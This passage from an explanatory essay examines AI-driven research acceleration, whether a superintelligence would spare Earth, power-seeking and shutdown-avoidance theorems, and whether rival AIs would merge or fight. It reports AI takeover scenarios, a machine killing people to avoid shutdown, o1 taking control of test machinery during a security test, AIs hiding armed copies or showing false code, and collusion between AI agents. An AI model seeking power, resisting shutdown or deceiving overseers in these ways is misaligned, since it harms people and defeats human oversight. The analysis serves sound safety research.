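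Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the 19 months before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

There are several reasons for caution. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. The index covers well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar speed-up on three public measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, a set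 of unusual machine-learning problems, but the data were too limited to be sure.

In September, OpenAI gave a more guarded account of its own progress. Its researchers were contributing code faster, and in August they ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI thought agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but it expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. Its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments were due to AI.

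Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought METR's findings meant that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. He stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who had earlier estimated r for computer hardware, was more cautious about what would come next. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separated how soon AI will do all AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating, two questions that people often merge. He thought the report was strong evidence that full automation would come sooner, but only moderate evidence for an explosion. A doubling in speed without a matching acceleration in computing power is evidence against the view of some economists that the supply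 of chips already limits progress. But a shortage of chips could still limit it later, when AI labour is far more plentiful. On the second question, he concluded that it "still could go either way".

That seems the fairest reading. A twofold speed-up while people are still in charge is compatible with an r of 0.5 or 2, because r describes what happens once they no longer are. Davidson expected full automation to make progress two or three times as fast even without an explosion, and he doubted society could cope with that.

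### What speed would change

An AI that could do a century of research in a month would still need mines, factories and launchers to take planets apart for a Matrioshka brain. That industry would start small and have to double about 50 times, which would take decades on the estimates in the last section. The builder needs machines that can do every job in the industry, and slow progress could eventually produce them without an intelligence explosion.

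The speed of improvement matters more for who would be in control when construction began. Suppose two projects have equally many chips and one is three months behind the other. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the other's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 8 times as efficient, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. A three-month lag could therefore be a minor disadvantage or enough to decide the competition.

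The second project might catch up by copying the leader's methods or buying more chips, as Hanson would expect. Buying eight times as many chips would make up for an eightfold disadvantage in software, but nobody could buy enough to make up for an 8,000-fold one. Secrecy would make copying harder, and METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on models that the public had never used. With r well above 1, a small lead could therefore become decisive before anyone had built a new factory. With r below 1, several projects would probably reach similar abilities, and they would have time to decide how to deal with one another before anyone dismantled the planets.

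## Would a superintelligence spare the Earth?

A superintelligence that cared nothing for people would probably not spare the Earth once it could use the whole solar system, because it would have no reason to give up even a tiny share of the resources. Sparing the Earth's sunlight could mean giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a machine that cared about people very slightly might let them live. Leaving the planet's rock alone would be a sacrifice millions of times larger, so such a machine might keep the people and still use the planet.

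### The resource argument

The case for expecting the worst has four premises:

1. The system has open-ended goals, so it could always achieve a little more of what it is aiming at.
2. More matter and energy would help it do so.
3. It can take the matter and energy of the solar system.
4. Nothing in its goals protects people or the place where they live.

A machine that fitted this description would use the Earth as it used everything else, without any hostility towards us.

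The argument goes back to the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because nearly any goal gives it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from his website, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play good chess. More computing power would improve its game, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a motive to hurry, since resources it takes early will last longer and nobody else can use them.

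The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. In a later book, Bostrom imagined a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. People might threaten that goal, and they would certainly be material the machine could use to pursue it.

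A superintelligence might kill us to stop us from switching it off or building a rival. It would have this motive mainly at the start, while we could still do those things, and the motive would not depend on how little sunlight we need. It might instead disarm us and leave us alive. Separately, we might die as a side effect of its industry, as birds do when farmers drain a marsh. That danger would grow with the industry, and it would be greatest when we were too weak to threaten the machine.

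### What have the theorems proved?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied decision problems in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They asked which actions would be best under most ways of distributing the rewards.

In a simple case, an agent can settle permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If we assign ten different rewards to the states at random, shutdown gets the largest reward a tenth of the time, so the best policy avoids shutdown in nine cases out of ten. Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it by the average reward an agent could expect from a given state onwards. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average,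 while an agent that can choose between two states gets 2/3.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, in problems with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that agents would take resources from others. Its theorems also cover only optimal policies, and real systems are rarely optimal.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the resource argument needs much more than this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three claims: that power would be useful to many agents, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

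He also found an awkward consequence of counting states. If designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, called Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep, then by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering Dreamland and never leaving. If real agents would do that, the shutdown problem has an easy solution. But if they would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, we can predict little about what they will do from the number of states.

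I find no good way around that dilemma for anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast.

Shuffled rewards are also a poor model of how anyone gets their values. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her was not equally likely to end up with the opposite preference. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

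Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested Bostrom's thesis more directly. He imagined a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He proved that in any one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, he found that Sia tends to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that lead to more choices later. (Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.) Gallow found no general tendency to acquire resources or even to stay alive. For example, Sia would often play a round of Russian roulette if surviving it led to further choices and the safe option led to none.

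Gallow's result is a good answer to the claim that rationality alone makes a machine dangerous. But his examples leave out the main effect of resources, which is to make almost any plan more likely to work. Tarsney (2025) included this effect in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* by defining an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If a new position widens that range in every direction, an agent with random goals will almost certainly prefer it.

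Few real choices are so simple. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the others equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the others equally will rule that one out. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second option, which gives that outcome a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Ranking the two options by power therefore can't predict what both agents will do. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of power can predict the choices of every random agent.

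The exception is near-absolute power, which nearly every agent in Tarsney's framework would find attractive unless gaining it required giving up too much or the alternative was already very good. A machine that could rebuild the solar system would have close to that much power. Tarsney also noted that one agent's power need not reduce another's. Friends ordering a pizza, for example, might each be willing to accept whatever the others suggest. Such accommodation would be harder between people and a machine that both wanted the same planet.

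All these results concern agents with unknown or random goals. The resource argument doesn't need these results if companies train systems whose goals happen to be open-ended. Yudkowsky argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that they will, because persistence makes an AI good at hard problems. During a security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. It searched the network, found a way to control the test machinery, and started a new copy of the program that output the answer. o1 was impressively persistent, but its task had a definite end, unlike a goal that no amount of energy would satisfy.

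Yudkowsky's stronger point is that a system might have a hundred different goals, and a single open-ended one would be enough to make it try to capture all of the Sun's energy. If each goal independently had a 3 percent chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be about 95 percent. The 3 percent is only an illustration, but a designer who wanted a system that would stop at less would have to make sure none of its goals was open-ended.

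### How much would the Earth cost?

Some people who want AI developed as fast as possible say that a superintelligence would leave us alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky replied that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, has $170 billion but won't give you $77. The Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's fortune.

The fraction is easy to check. The Earth blocks a disc of area πR² from a sphere of area 4πd², where R is its radius and d its distance from the Sun. Its share is therefore

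(R/2d)² = (6,371 km ÷ 299 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10.

The Earth has about 0.2 percent of the planets' total mass, a share five million times as large as its share of the sunlight.

| What the machine would give up | Share of the total | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output | $77 |
| A simple hole in a swarm at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10^-5 of the Sun's output | $2.3 million |
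| The Earth's matter | 0.2% of the planets' mass | $380 million |

The hole would let out more sunlight than the Earth receives because the Sun is not a point. To let light from the whole solar disc reach the Earth, a hole at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres wide, and most of the light passing through it would miss the Earth. The builder could catch the stray light with more collectors farther out, or close the hole and light the Earth with lamps. Either method could bring the energy given up back towards Yudkowsky's figure.

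How much computing capacity a superintelligence would give up by sparing the Earth depends on what it needs the matter for. By Wright's rule, a large shell's computing rate grows only as the fourth root of its mass, so a superintelligence that had used every other planet would gain just 0.06 percent by adding the Earth. But Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium, which are poor materials for solid machinery. The Earth has half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so if the superintelligence could use only rocky planets, sparing the Earth would reduce the computing rate by about 16 percent.

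These estimates of what a superintelligence would lose by sparing the Earth also apply only to a machine that already controls the solar system. A young superintelligence confined to the Earth would have to give up most of the resources it could reach, or at least accept a delay while it moved its industry into space.

### What would a swarm do to an untouched Earth?

A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would block our daylight and leave us only the swarm's infrared glow. At Mercury's distance, the swarm would shine most strongly at a wavelength of 4.6 micrometres. Plants use light between about 0.4 and 0.7 micrometres, so crops would fail. The Earth might not freeze, because it would receive roughly as much energy as before and reflect less of it.

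If the swarm doubled every eight months, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, it would go from blocking 1 percent of the sunlight to blocking all of it in less than four and a half years.

A shell outside the Earth's orbit would leave us in daylight but heat us from every direction, like the walls of an oven. If its inner surface was as warm as its outer one, each square metre of the Earth would receive an extra L/(4πR²) watts, where L is the Sun's output and R the shell's radius. The Earth now absorbs an average of 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Adding the extra heat gives the following, before any melting ice or additional water vapour makes things worse:

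| Shell at the distance of | Extra heat per square metre | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 590 watts | 92 °C |
| Jupiter | 50 watts | 12 °C |
| Saturn | 15 watts | 4 °C |
| Neptune | 1.5 watts | 0.4 °C |

For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square meter. A shiny inner surface wouldn't help, because it would reflect whatever heat it didn't emit. Wright's optical circulators could help, or a sunshade could offset the heat from a shell at Jupiter's distance by blocking about a fifth of Earth's sunlight. Anyone who can enclose a star could build either one, but someone would have to want to.

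Industry on Earth might do the damage before the machine needed even one planet's worth of rock. People use about 20 trillion watts. If that doubled every year, as in Binder's automated economy, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. If the extra energy came from nuclear fusion, the waste heat alone would eventually warm the planet by nearly 10 °C.

### Would slight concern be enough?

Arnault does give money away. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong put Arnault's donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77 that represents Earth's sunlight in the comparison. But the comparison was meant to show only that Arnault's wealth by itself gives him no reason to spend $77 on you, even though he could easily spend it on something he wanted.

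This leaves open whether a superintelligence would want us to survive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, has argued that it might care about us a little. Carl Shulman, another researcher, largely agrees. Christiano could point out that people are often kind, even though evolution wasn't designed to make them so. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has argued at length against relying on a superintelligence to care.

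Yudkowsky's point about a system with a hundred goals gives Christiano some support, because if one goal is likely to be open-ended, another might concern people. But many different goals would give a machine a reason to seek more energy, while far fewer would give it a reason to let actual people go on living in ways they would choose. It might instead care about a distorted version of us, or keep us as pets.

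How much the machine cares about us also matters. Suppose it values its use of the entire solar system at 1 and our survival at w. It will keep us alive only if doing so means giving up less than w. If w is one in a million, it would light the Earth with lamps, but it would not give up 0.2 percent of the planets' mass.

It could also keep us alive with fewer resources than sparing the Earth would take. Yudkowsky noted that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If each person needed 1,000 tonnes of space habitat, housing all of us would take little more than a billionth of the Earth's mass. A machine that cared slightly about us might therefore move us and dismantle the planet. Another reader pointed out that the habitat would still take some resources, and a machine that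 valued us at only a dollar wouldn't pay for it.

The hope that a superintelligence would care slightly about us is probably the best of those that don't depend on controlling it. Slight concern makes our survival more plausible than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests, but it gives little reason to expect us to keep the Earth.

### Could people pay for their sunlight?

Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs less labour than Sylvania to make either hot dogs or buns, and each country wants 30 of both. By specialising and trading, Freedonia cuts its work from 26 hours to 25, and Sylvania from 50 to 45. The law does not imply that a superintelligence would always do better by trading with us than by destroying us.

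But the law compares trading with not trading. It doesn't cover the possibility that Freedonia could take Sylvania's land and use it more productively. Horses could still do useful work after the car was invented, but for many owners that work was no longer worth the cost of hay.

The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 22 million watts per person. With chips no better than today's, that would power more than 2,000 brains' worth of computing at de Garis's figure. At Wright's limit, it would power about 700 billion brains' worth. To earn this sunlight by working, each person would have to produce more than all that computing could.

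Matthew Barnett, who criticised the essay in its comments, had a better argument for peace. People would fight hard against a machine that tried to take them apart, and fighting is destructive, so a bargain might suit both sides. This argument holds as long as we can do serious damage. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky expects the machine to develop technology that makes us easy to ignore or remove. If so, the machine would have to keep an early bargain long after we could no longer enforce it. Other AIs might enforce it for us if they had a reason to care whether we survived.

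### Might someone be watching?

A superintelligence might also spare us to protect its reputation. One of the essay's readers suggested that if it ever met alien AIs, they would want to know how it had treated its makers before they trusted it. Until it was sure that no one else was out there, keeping us alive would take few resources and would be evidence of good faith. It might also spare us because it suspected that it was in a simulation, and that whoever was running the simulation wanted to see what it would do.

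Even a small suspicion that killing us would backfire could be enough to make the machine spare us. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance that killing us would make it lose 1 percent of its resources, the expected loss would be 10^-8 of those resources. That is about 20 times the lowest estimate of what it would give up by leaving us our sunlight, but far less than what it would give up by leaving the Earth's matter unused.

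But the machine would have to guess what the watchers wanted. Some might punish it for wasting resources on us. Others might not care, and one commenter thought a superintelligence would see people as a kind of rock, which nobody can make or break a deal with. Caution favours sparing us only if the machine has some reason to think that watchers who approve of mercy are more likely or more powerful than those who don't. The need to win the trust of strangers is one such reason, though a weak one.

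### Would people eat the Sun?

A Matrioshka brain would leave the Sun intact. In *On Eating the Sun* (2025), Jessica Taylor argued that advanced AI would instead turn at least half of the Sun's mass into computers, fuel and other machinery, probably within 10,000 years. The Sun holds nearly all the mass and energy within four light-years, and Lloyd's limit on computing speed is proportional to energy. Taylor thought that rival powers would dismantle the Sun to get ahead of one another, and that a single coordinated power would do the same because it could convert the machines into something else later.

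The 10,000-year timetable is doubtful. One reader pointed out that pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as it emits in 20 million years. The Sun's own heat would supply around half of that, but supplying most of the rest in 10,000 years would still take roughly a thousand times the Sun's present power. Taylor expected a superintelligence to find a way but didn't show how.

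If a superintelligence mined the Sun, the Earth's rock would hardly be worth taking, because the Earth has only three millionths of the Sun's mass. We would lose the Sun, but artificial light could replace the sunlight that reaches us, using less than a billionth of the Sun's present output.

Another reader objected that this would probably never happen if people stayed in control. Most people would want to keep living on the Earth in their own bodies and raising children there, and no remotely democratic government would get a majority to dismantle the Sun in a few years. If it did happen under human rule, it would most likely be under a fanatical dictatorship. Others answered that people would hardly notice a good replacement for the Sun, and that waiting would mean losing resources elsewhere. By one estimate in the comments, a two-year delay would put about 200 galaxies permanently out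 of reach.

The objection seems right that most people would choose to keep the Sun, and they could do so without giving up much. A thousandth of the Sun's mass is more than 300 times the Earth's mass, and other stars have no known inhabitants. But a vote to keep the Sun would work only if the machines still obeyed the voters.

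## Would rival superintelligences merge or fight?

Rival superintelligences would usually gain more from a deal than from a war, and they might be able to make deals that people can't, such as merging into a single system. They could still fight if they misjudged each other's strength, could not make their promises binding, or committed themselves to incompatible demands. Neither a merger nor a war would protect people by itself.

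### One or many?

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. It could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A singleton may contain millions of agents who disagree, as a country does, provided none of them can overthrow it.

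Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from bands of hunters to states and international organisations. He also thought a breakthrough in AI might give someone a decisive lead, which they could use to stop others from catching up. But he noted that some technologies, such as cryptography, might make central control harder.

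Building a Dyson swarm could turn a small lead into a decisive one. If two rivals doubled their solar collectors every eight months, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the one that started a year earlier would have nearly three times as many. If the collectors doubled every month, it would have about 4,000 times as many. It could also put its collectors closer to the Sun, where they would block sunlight from reaching its rival's.

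Hanson expected many competing systems. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who planned in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used either. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that one team can rarely supply all the small innovations it needs.

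He also listed conditions that affect how far a winner gets ahead. The gap tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when winning once makes it easier to win again, and small when competitors need one another's products or can copy one another's methods. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself, which he thought helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Neither could say how strong each effect would be for AI, so a world with several superintelligences is a serious possibility.

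### What would it mean to merge?

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trading takes bargaining and contracts, while merging creates a larger organisation whose staff have their own interests. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that AIs could avoid both problems. By merging, he meant that two AIs build a third, which pursues a weighted average of their goals, and then give it everything they own. If U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome satisfies each of the original AIs, the new one maximises

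U = w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much A's goals count.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a rational compromise within a group must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His theorem assumes that the group and all its members follow the standard rules for rational choice under uncertainty, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

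John Nash's bargaining solution, from 1950, is one way to choose them. It selects the outcome that makes the product

(U_A − d_A) × (U_B − d_B)

as large as possible, where d_A and d_B are what each side would get without a deal. A side that would do well without a deal therefore gets more from one.

A weighted average can leave one AI's project with nothing when both AIs want the same resource. Suppose each wants as much of the Sun's energy as possible for its own project. If w is 0.51, the merged AI will spend all the energy on A's project, because each unit counts for slightly more there. If each project gained less and less from extra energy, the merged AI would divide it. Otherwise the two AIs would have to fix the division in advance, perhaps by building a machine that must spend half of the energy on each project.

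### Why would rational rivals fight?

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from finding it.

Suppose two AIs dispute the solar system, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 percent of what they are fighting over. Each then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. Nash's bargaining rule gives each of them half. Even if nobody fights, the split depends on who would probably win. If A had a 70 percent chance of winning, A would expect 0.56 from a war and B would expect 0.24, so the rule would give A 0.66.

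A deal becomes impossible when the two sides together expect more than the whole prize:

| Situation | A expects from fighting | B expects from fighting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the odds are even | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| A believes it has a 70% chance, B believes it has 60% | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.04 |
| Whoever attacks first has a 65% chance | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.04 |

In the second row, both sides are too confident to accept any split. This can happen only if the war would destroy less than half of the prize, because otherwise even two sides certain of victory would do at least as well by sharing equally.

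Exchanging information may not solve this problem, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its plans. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies. Fearon argued that Japan could not convince the Russians of this without revealing how it intended to fight, which would have made winning harder.

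In the third row, the two sides agree about everything but still can't keep the peace. Fearon compared them to gunslingers who would each rather live quietly than have a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He thought that striking first rarely gives such a large advantage, but that smaller advantages still make war more likely by leaving less room for a deal.

The problem is similar when one side will soon be much stronger. Suppose the odds are even today, but A is improving faster and will have a 90 percent chance of winning next year. B can expect 0.4 from a war now but only 0.08 from a war next year, when A would need to offer it barely more than that. A would promise B half of everything forever to avoid a war today, but it would have good reason to break the promise later. B may therefore attack now, although both would be better off if A could commit to keeping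 its promise. Fearon stressed that B can have reason to attack even if it doesn't fear being attacked, because the peace it would later have to accept is bad enough. De Garis's Terrans are in much the same position as B.

Rapid self-improvement would increase this danger because the odds might change within weeks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to governments and argues that their inability to make binding promises adds to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

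Fearon found it less convincing that rivals fight because they can't divide what they want. They can usually pay each other compensation or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Sunlight is also very easy to divide. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of winning a war and agrees to a draw with the same odds. If A would attack anyway after losing the draw, B has to win both the draw and the war, so its chance of success falls from 10 percent to 1 percent.

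### Could AIs make promises they can't break?

Unlike people, who can't show each other their intentions, programs can exchange code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used this to change the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the original game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts.

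One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and a player who switches to any other program gets betrayed. Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone.

Requiring identical code is fragile, because one extra space would prevent cooperation. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied programs that use mathematical proofs instead. One of them cooperates only if it can find a proof, below a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a system of logic can prove that a statement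 would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. The programs' code guarantees that they will cooperate if a short enough proof of their cooperation exists, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that one does.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since formalized this theory so that a computer can check it. They also simulated populations in which successful programs spread, and found that cooperation generally increased as programs gained more information about one another. Mutual betrayal remained a possible equilibrium, so open code does not guarantee cooperation.

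Open code could remove both of Fearon's main causes of war. Two AIs that shared all their information should come much closer to agreeing about who would win a war. The stronger one could also show that its code would make it keep a promise even after its rival could no longer punish it, if it could not rewrite that code.

If existing code is too hard to check, the AIs could build a successor together. Dai thought it would be much easier to verify a new AI during its construction than to prove what code an old one was running. The AIs would still have to hand over their resources without leaving either side vulnerable, perhaps in small steps or with help from a trusted third party. Dai considered a related plan in which groups of AIs rewrite themselves to share one goal, and saw that it might stop when two groups remained, because no third party would be left.

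Shared goals could also favour a single system for economic reasons. A company usually stops growing when the difficulty of coordinating its staff outweighs the advantages of size. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, would avoid most of this difficulty. A country that put its whole economy under one AI might therefore outcompete countries that did not. Hanson has pointed out that copies with identical values can still coordinate poorly, because they can lack information about what the others are doing. If several countries followed Dai's reasoning, there would be several giant AIs, at least at first.

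### What could still prevent a deal?

An AI might show its rival harmless code and run something else, or keep an armed copy of itself hidden in the asteroid belt. Even honest disclosure might not help. Today's AI systems consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can read their goals from them. A superintelligence might understand itself better, or design a successor with goals that were easier to inspect. It would have a reason to do so, because other AIs could then trust it, but they could also use what they learned about how it works to attack it.

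Proving that another program will fail to find something may take longer than the program's own search, as Duclaux and colleagues explain. An AI might therefore run out of time to verify even a sincere promise.

Open code also allows too many deals. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs that read each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure alone. In the example with even odds, a split of 0.59 to 0.41 would be as stable as an equal one. If A first commits to accepting no less than 0.59, B's best response is to take 0.41. But if B has already made the same commitment, their demands add up to 1.18 and they go to war, which leaves each with an expected 0.4.

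This is a commitment race. More intelligence may not prevent it, because an AI that foresees the race has a reason to commit even earlier, before it has learned much about its rival.

One defence against greedy demands is for B to accept an offer of 0.41 only half the time and otherwise fight. If A demanded 0.59, it would then expect (0.59 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.495, slightly less than the 0.5 from an equal split. That should deter A if it learns of B's policy in time and both regard an equal split as fair. If A thinks its contribution entitles it to 0.59, the same policy leads to war half the time.

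Some goals don't allow a compromise. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI succeeds only if it turns at least 60 percent of the universe into paperclips, and another only if it turns at least 60 percent into staples. A merged AI that weighted both goals equally would pursue whichever was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. They could toss a coin first and build a successor that pursued only the winner's goal. But they would jointly have to prefer the coin toss to the certainty of pursuing either goal, which the standard theory of rational choice doesn't allow.

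Dai also showed that different beliefs can prevent a merger. In one example, two AIs find a locked alien safe and can pay a dollar to try a combination. The contents are worth 3 units to each of them, and the dollar is worth 2 units spent elsewhere. Each is 90 percent sure that it knows the combination, but they have different ones in mind, so at least one must be wrong. Separately, each would expect 2.7 units from trying its own combination, so it would pay the dollar. An AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, expect only 1.35 units, and leave the safe alone. Both would therefore refuse to merge.

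Distance might make a deal less necessary. An attack on another star would take years to arrive, and the attackers would have to plan it with old information while the defenders kept building. If an attacker had only a 30 percent chance of winning, each side would expect 0.24 from starting a war, and any split that gave A between 0.24 and 0.76 would keep the peace. Rivals around different stars could then coexist without merging or trusting each other much. Bostrom noted that many singletons could exist if they were too far apart to affect one another. Around a single star, distance would offer much less protection, especially to collectors made of thin foil.

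### What have experiments with language models found?

Researchers have begun to test some of these ideas on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first asked models to read 239 programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and predict which would always cooperate with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with nonsense.

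They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Between rounds, each copy could read its rival's previous program and write a new one. They told some copies simply to get a high score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive copies tried more tricks but did not score much better than their opponents. In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, the programs read each other's code most in the first round and later relied more on how the game had gone.

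The researchers also calculated which instructions would spread if high scorers multiplied, and found that whether honesty survived depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. In the coin game, copies instructed only to get a high score took over.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested models without giving them access to each other's code. In one game they shared a network, and in the other they acted as firms choosing how much to produce. The models tended to maximise their combined profit when they were asked to think about several rounds and told that one player's gain need not be another's loss. The results depended on the wording of the instructions and on the model.

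Cooperation between firms can harm everyone else. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their total output. If they compete, each makes a profit of 1/9. If they cooperate to limit output, each makes 1/8, which is 12.5 percent more, while their customers' benefit falls by 44 percent.

These experiments show that current models can read simple strategic code and that they often cooperate when the instructions encourage it. They are very weak evidence about superintelligence, because the researchers chose the goals, the programs were short, and the models' training data probably included discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. No player could hide its code, copy itself or seize its opponent's computer, and players could lose only points.

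### Would a star-sized mind stay one mind?

A merger or an outright victory might not last if the resulting mind then spread around a star. A message takes up to 17 minutes to cross a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun. A part of the shell that thought a million times faster than a person would experience those 17 minutes as about 32 years and wait 64 years for a reply. At Neptune's distance, it would wait about 1,900 years for a reply, so each part would have to make most of its decisions alone.

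Even before then, the machine would probably consist of many copies. *AGIs as collectives* argues that anyone who trains a single powerful AI will have strong reasons to copy it and let the copies share what they learn, and that it may make sense to treat the whole group as one AI.

Whether the copies stay united depends partly on their goals. If they all want the universe to contain more paperclips, they have no reason to fight, at least until they disagree about how to make them. But if each copy wants its own survival and control over resources, they become rivals as soon as they exist, even though their code is identical.

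Goals may also change gradually, a process known as value drift. Suppose a swarm has a million regions and each has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of adopting different goals. On average, one region would do so every thousand years, or about every year if the chance were one in a million. Even rare changes might matter, because a region that cared more about its own growth than its neighbours did about theirs could expand at their expense.

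A careful builder could prevent much of this. Each region could store several copies of its goals and correct any that differed from the rest. If each of three copies had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of error, the chance that at least two had errors would be about three in a billion billion. Neighbouring regions could also inspect one another without waiting for messages from the far side of the Sun.

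Drift that comes from learning is harder to prevent. Two regions might keep the same instruction to "protect people" but learn things that led them to disagree about what counts as a person. The builder could stop distant regions from learning anything that might change how they understood their goals, but that would make them less useful. It might instead accept some disagreement. By Bostrom's definition, the swarm would still be a singleton as long as no region could overthrow the whole.

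### Where would this leave people?

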